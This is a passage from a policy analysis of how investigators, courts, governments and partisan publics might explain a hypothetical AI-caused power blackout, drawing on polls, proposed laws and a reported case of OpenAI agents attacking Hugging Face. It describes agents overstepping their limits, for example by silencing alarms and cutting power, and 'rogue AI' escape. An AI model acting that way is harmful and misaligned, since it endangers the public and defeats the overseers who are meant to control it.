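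Courts face a similar problem with employees. An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, even by a forbidden method, such as speeding to make a delivery. The employer usually does not have to pay if the driver causes harm while using the van for a personal trip. By analogy, the agent was still doing its job when it silenced the alarms, so there is a good case for making the grid operator pay, even if most people would call the agent rogue.

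The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because the people who build and operate them can't predict their behavior well enough to deserve the blame. But the grid operator still seems to deserve some blame, because the company could have foreseen that an agent with control of the breakers might do serious damage, even though its manager could not have predicted how the agent would silence the alarms.

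The public may assign blame differently from a court. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's experiment chose hacking to meet a user's vague goal, participants blamed the AI more than the user. Investigators could avoid some confusion by describing what happened, for example "the agent cut the power to silence alarms that a manager had told it to stop", instead of choosing a label. But headline writers would probably shorten that description to "rogue AI" or "human error".

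### Hosted, stolen and released models

How much investigators can prove depends heavily on where the model was running.

| Evidence | Model on its developer's servers | Stolen copy | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was told and what it wrote | The developer may have a record | Only the thief may have a record | Only the user may have a record |
| Who was using it | Account and payment records | No customer account, so investigators must trace the computers | The same |
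| Exact version | The developer may have a saved copy | The developer has the original, but not the thief's changes | Anyone can get the original, but not the user's changes |
| Who can repeat the tests | The developer and anyone it admits | The same | Anyone with suitable computers |

A hosted model leaves the best records, but they belong to a company that may be to blame. With a released model, independent engineers could test the original version without permission, which might persuade people who distrust the developer. But the engineers would know much less about who ran the model and how that person had changed it. A cloud company's rental records might help, unless the user owned the computers.

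The Hugging Face case was unusually easy in this respect because OpenAI was running the agents itself. If a stranger had been running an open-weight model on rented machines, nobody might have come forward.

### What the holders of the evidence want

Everyone who holds a record of the blackout has a preferred explanation. The developer would rather blame a criminal who misused its model or a contractor who set it up badly, because a model that acted on its own would cast doubt on every other copy the company sells. The contractor and the grid operator, who know the agent's instructions and permissions, would rather blame a fault in the model. A government may have intercepted messages that nobody else can check. It may prefer blaming a foreign culprit to facing questions about why its regulators let an agent control the breakers, although a government in trade talks with China might be reluctant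 to accuse China. Campaigners for limits on AI would prefer to blame a rogue AI. They seldom hold the records, but they could publicize a leaked transcript before the agent's instructions became public.

People who prefer one explanation can mislead others without lying. If an intruder had logged in a week before the blackout and done nothing, the developer could blame the intruder by publishing only the genuine log entries for that visit. But a preferred explanation may also be true, so a motive is a reason to ask for the complete records, not to assume the explanation is false.

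*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France handled such a conflict of interest. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer.

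Acting against FlowGPT's developer, a national asset, meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks, which could have been biased. When the organizers then introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards, the officials lost their leverage over the developer.

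These exercises show that a government could have a reason to favor a false explanation. If FlowGPT had acted on its own, admitting it would have embarrassed the government even more than criminal misuse did. The exercises can't show whether a government would act on that reason, because the officials already knew that criminals were responsible. The participants wanted independent technical capacity and a regular flow of information from developers, and Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get that information. A government that pays for a model therefore has a better chance of seeing the evidence, but also a stronger motive to play it down.

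### Who has to report an incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). But the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener called this omission a mistake. The law counts the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the blackout should qualify, unlike the Hugging Face attack.

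In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the kind of failure OpenAI had just had, but the developer would still hold the evidence.

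New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties help only once a developer suspects that its model was involved, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California also exempts such incident reports from its public records law, so people who doubted the official explanation could not read them.

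### Outside evaluators and an investigation board

METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's agents because the company invited them. The EU's law, however, lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, AI companies in the United States still largely investigate their own incidents, which critics see as a conflict of interest.

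Two bills from the fall of 2026 would create an investigation board. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, in September. The president would appoint five members and the Senate would confirm them. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but could not regulate anyone. It would investigate major incidents at federal agencies and in critical infrastructure, including the blackout. It would also collect voluntary, anonymous reports of near misses, so investigators might have seen similar behavior from an agent before a disaster.

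Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. It would create a board inside the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reported that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. That would separate cause from blame, and engineers might speak more freely if the board's report could not find them liable. Both bills were still proposals at the end of November.

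Markey's board seems more likely to persuade doubters than a board inside CISA. CISA helps protect critical infrastructure, so a board inside it might have to criticize its own agency after a blackout. Another bill introduced on November 18 would worsen this conflict of interest by formally putting the Department of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating security with the information technology industry. The department's previous board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies in January 2025 when the new Trump administration dismissed its members. Senate confirmation would make Markey's board harder to ignore, although a president would still choose whom to nominate.

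### The US-China incident channel

If an agent escaped in one country and caused a blackout in another, the best records would be in the first country. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

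The channel's practical details are still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. China's summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News put the next AI dialogue on November 27. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had happened or that the channel was working.

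In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. He thought both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be. California's law missed the kind of incident he described, which shows how hard it could be to write such a requirement. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents or unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks with AI. If a government had to say which kind of incident it was reporting, it might need weeks to be sure, and by then the warning would be of little use.

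Beijing would also have to believe the warning. American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, and the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic, according to attendees interviewed by the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The incidents of 2026 make the danger harder to dismiss, but a state that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident once the victim traced the attack. An early warning would be more convincing if it included technical details that helped the other country stop the agent, because a deliberate attacker would have little reason to provide them.

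## Whether political parties would divide over an AI disaster

Investigators might prove that an AI agent caused the blackout and still fail to convince one party's supporters. No pollster seems to have asked Americans which of the four explanations they would believe, so a forecast has to start from what Republicans and Democrats think about AI, China and the government. Supporters of both parties are similarly worried about AI. They disagree more about what the government should do, and most about the politicians in charge.

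### How far apart the parties are

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover two rounds of questions, asked mostly of the same 1,300 or so people. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from AIPI, an advocacy group, and *Trump and AI* (2026) is a September survey of 1,007 likely voters.

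News outlets reported the other polls in the table. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) gave figures from YouGov, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. Blaze News (2026) broke down a Politico poll by respondents' 2024 vote. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported NBC's exit poll from the November 2026 midterms.

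| Survey | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should address it | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
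| AIPI, June 2026 | Support export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 65% | 39% | 26 |
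| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Partisan gaps are mostly small when people judge the danger, wider when they judge the government's response, and widest when the question names a politician. The main exception is the speed of AI development, where the gap was 9 points in YouGov's May poll and about 25 in the AP-NORC poll five months later. Between the two polls, President Trump argued against slowing down, so some Republicans may have followed his cue. But the polls came from different pollsters, and polls on the origin of COVID-19 differed by more than that within a single month.

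Majorities of both parties told Annenberg that the government had done too little, but the Democratic majority was much larger. The gap barely changed between the two survey rounds, from 24 points to 22. The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to that news.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the relative lack of polarization over AI "particularly striking". The 65-point gap over Harris and Trump was the smallest for any of the eight issues that Annenberg tested, but it is still very large. Many respondents probably knew little about either politician's AI policy and could have just named the one they preferred. People might also judge an explanation of the blackout by whether they liked the politician who announced it.

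In the Wisconsin survey, views of AI's risks differed more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% saw AI as very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of those 65 and over.

### Which explanation each party would find easiest to believe

Supporters of both parties could easily believe that a foreign attack caused the disaster. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Republicans would probably accept an accusation against China more readily than Democrats would. They care more about competing with China, and far more of them suspected that China had released the COVID-19 virus deliberately. Democrats might more readily accept an accusation against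 Russia, as they did over the hack of the Democratic National Committee.

The polls also suggest that people in both parties could believe in a rogue AI. However, AIPI's question combined the risk of losing control with a call for Congress to act, so some people may have agreed with only half of it. The Wisconsin survey gives a stronger reason for doubt, because 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who agrees with that statement would have to look for a person behind the blackout. Yet 65% thought such systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, so at least 7% agreed with both statements. Eom and colleagues collected these answers nine months before the Hugging Face attack and did not break them down by party.

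Blaming only the criminal who used the AI would probably not satisfy either party. When AIPI asked people to choose between safety rules for developers and leaving all responsibility with users, only 7% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans chose to leave it with users. The shares rose to 11% and 24% when the alternative was a temporary ban on building more powerful AI. Republicans in particular may prefer to blame users if blaming developers would halt AI development.

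Whether people called the blackout an understandable accident might depend on whose AI was involved. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in May, up from 1 point higher in 2024. These are points on the Harris Poll's reputation scale, so they can't be compared with the gaps in the table. The differences had also grown for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove certain safeguards from its models, the difference was only 1 point. Republicans might therefore be more forgiving than Democrats if OpenAI's agent caused the blackout, but not if Anthropic's did. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed what both parties think of OpenAI.

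### What the leaders had said by December 2026

Trump has resisted regulating AI, and he has opposed slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described its main parts as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

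The accord was still voluntary when officials met the companies on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and would announce by then how they planned to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The board committees were due to meet by January 31, 2027. These controls are meant to prevent AIs from going rogue. If an agent from one of these companies caused the blackout in 2027, a finding that it had gone rogue would imply that Trump's alternative to regulation had failed.

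In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force". It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its job was to keep America ahead (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Clayton could therefore be announcing the government's explanation of an AI disaster while leading an effort to promote the technology.

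The name of the technology is becoming political. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. On November 29, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) described the move as part of an attempt to repair the technology's image. If Republicans alone adopted the term, pollsters would struggle to ask about the cause of the blackout without using one party's word.

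Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to start with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Greg Casar endorsed her demand. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban in September. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency modeled on the agency that approves drugs. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that some incoming Democratic committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

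Republicans are divided too. Josh Hawley wants AI developers to be liable for harm, while Representative-elect Jace Yarbrough emphasizes beating China. Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, now leads a House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. The caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction and assess the causes. Moran's support could help convince Republicans of its findings, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas, and its members would rely on their contacts for information.

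### The case for a division like the one over COVID-19

By the time of the blackout, the leaders of the two parties might have reasons to prefer different explanations. A rogue AI would embarrass Trump, who had declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and strengthen the case of Democrats who had called for a pause. Trump could instead blame China, which would help his argument against slowing down. Democrats would have as much reason to dismiss evidence of a foreign attack as he would to exaggerate it.

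Republicans may still be open to Trump's cues on AI. In the September survey, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. Many of those who were unsure could accept Trump's account of an AI disaster, much as Danish voters followed their leaders on the budget deficit.

Democrats may be less willing to accept it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Democratic candidates also have little reason to defend AI companies. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* reported on a survey of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states. In it, 83% wanted the party's next presidential nominee to refuse money from AI companies, and 88% wanted the nominee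 to promise to pass a broad AI law within a year of taking office. The results circulated at a meeting hosted by a group that supports AI regulation, and the survey included no Republicans for comparison.

From January, a Republican president and a Democratic Congress could also run competing investigations. The United States could then have two official explanations, as Poland did for the Smolensk air crash, but Clayton and a congressional committee with subpoena power could issue theirs in the same month.

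### The case for agreement across parties

Party leaders may give their supporters inconsistent cues. Hawley and Moran have already supported measures against AI companies, so some Republicans might contradict a president who dismissed evidence against such a company, just as prominent Republicans contradicted the president over SolarWinds. Democrats could also hesitate to blame an AI company. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) described an industry campaign network with one branch supporting Democratic candidates and another supporting Republicans.

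Neither party has a settled reputation for handling AI well. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats, but an AP-NORC poll in October found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. The midterm exit poll doesn't show which party has the advantage on AI, because it combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike for raising their electricity bills.

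Many Trump voters already take the danger seriously. In the Politico poll, 61% of them thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% of Harris voters, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The idea of a rogue AI cutting off electricity would not seem strange to these Trump voters. Many Republicans could also blame the company without blaming the president.

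The harm from a disaster can be visible when its cause is not, so a disaster would probably make people take AI risk more seriously only after they accepted that an AI was involved. COVID-19 killed people in every state without producing agreement about its origin. People who expect agreement about an AI disaster also argue that it would persuade people whom warnings had not. The Engagious focus groups offer some support for this, since an account of the Hugging Face attack moved both conservatives and liberals.

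### When each outcome is likelier

How much the parties divided could depend on which explanation the White House chose. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both think a rogue AI and a foreign attack are equally likely to have caused the disaster. The Republican expects the administration to name the true cause 90% of the time, whichever it is. The Democrat expects it to blame a foreign state 95% of the time if one is responsible, but also 60% of the time if a rogue AI is responsible, because a foreign culprit would be less embarrassing.

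| What the administration announces | Republican's belief in it | Democrat's belief in it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign attack | 90% | 61% | 29 |
| A rogue AI | 90% | 89% | 1 |

The Democrat's low trust matters far less in the second case because the administration would be announcing something against its own interest. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was persuasive for the same reason. So Trump could probably do more than anyone else to get people to agree about a rogue AI, although doing so would go against his political interests.

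Other conditions would matter too:

| Condition | Division is likelier if | Agreement is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| Official investigations | The White House and Congress reach different conclusions | Both accept one inquiry before they know its result |
| The president's allies | They repeat his explanation for months | Several contradict him early |
| The AI's developer | The administration had vouched for the company's controls | Neither party has defended the company |
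| The evidence | It is secret or the developer controls it | The victim and the developer publish records that match |
| Other events | There is an election campaign or a crisis with China | There is neither |

Some conditions for division were in place by December 2026. The accord had tied the administration to six companies, and opponents were about to control the congressional committees. But the presidential election was almost two years away, and Republicans in Congress had no common position on AI.

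The parties could agree and still blame the wrong culprit. Almost every Spanish political leader at first wrongly blamed ETA for the Madrid bombings. Americans could unite more easily behind a false accusation against China than behind a true finding that an American company's AI had escaped.

### When countries blame each other

People in different countries might disagree even if the political parties within each country agreed. Suppose a Chinese company's agent accidentally caused a blackout in the United States. Americans might call it an attack, while people in China might think the United States was using a failure in its own grid as an excuse to punish a competitor. The same disagreement could happen in reverse if an American company's agent blacked out a Chinese city. In either case, the people who lost power would have little reason to trust evidence from the company's home government.

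Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI safety measures are needed, according to iDNES.cz. Their agreement may make it easier for their governments to compare evidence, but it would not necessarily persuade their publics. People in other countries might also take a side, as many Latin Americans did when they blamed a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19.

An ally's public could also blame an American company, and the US government for having relied on voluntary controls. If an OpenAI agent shut down Australia's health insurance system, rather than only opening files in it, Australians might not accept that nobody was at fault. Americans might ask why the system's operators had protected it so poorly. Both publics could still agree that the agent had acted without authorization.

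Opinion of AI is more favorable worldwide than in the United States. According to Axios, 59% of people surveyed globally in 2025 expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% the year before. People who like the technology might be slower to believe that it caused a disaster by itself, but just as quick to blame a foreign company for misusing it. No international survey seems to have tested either possibility.
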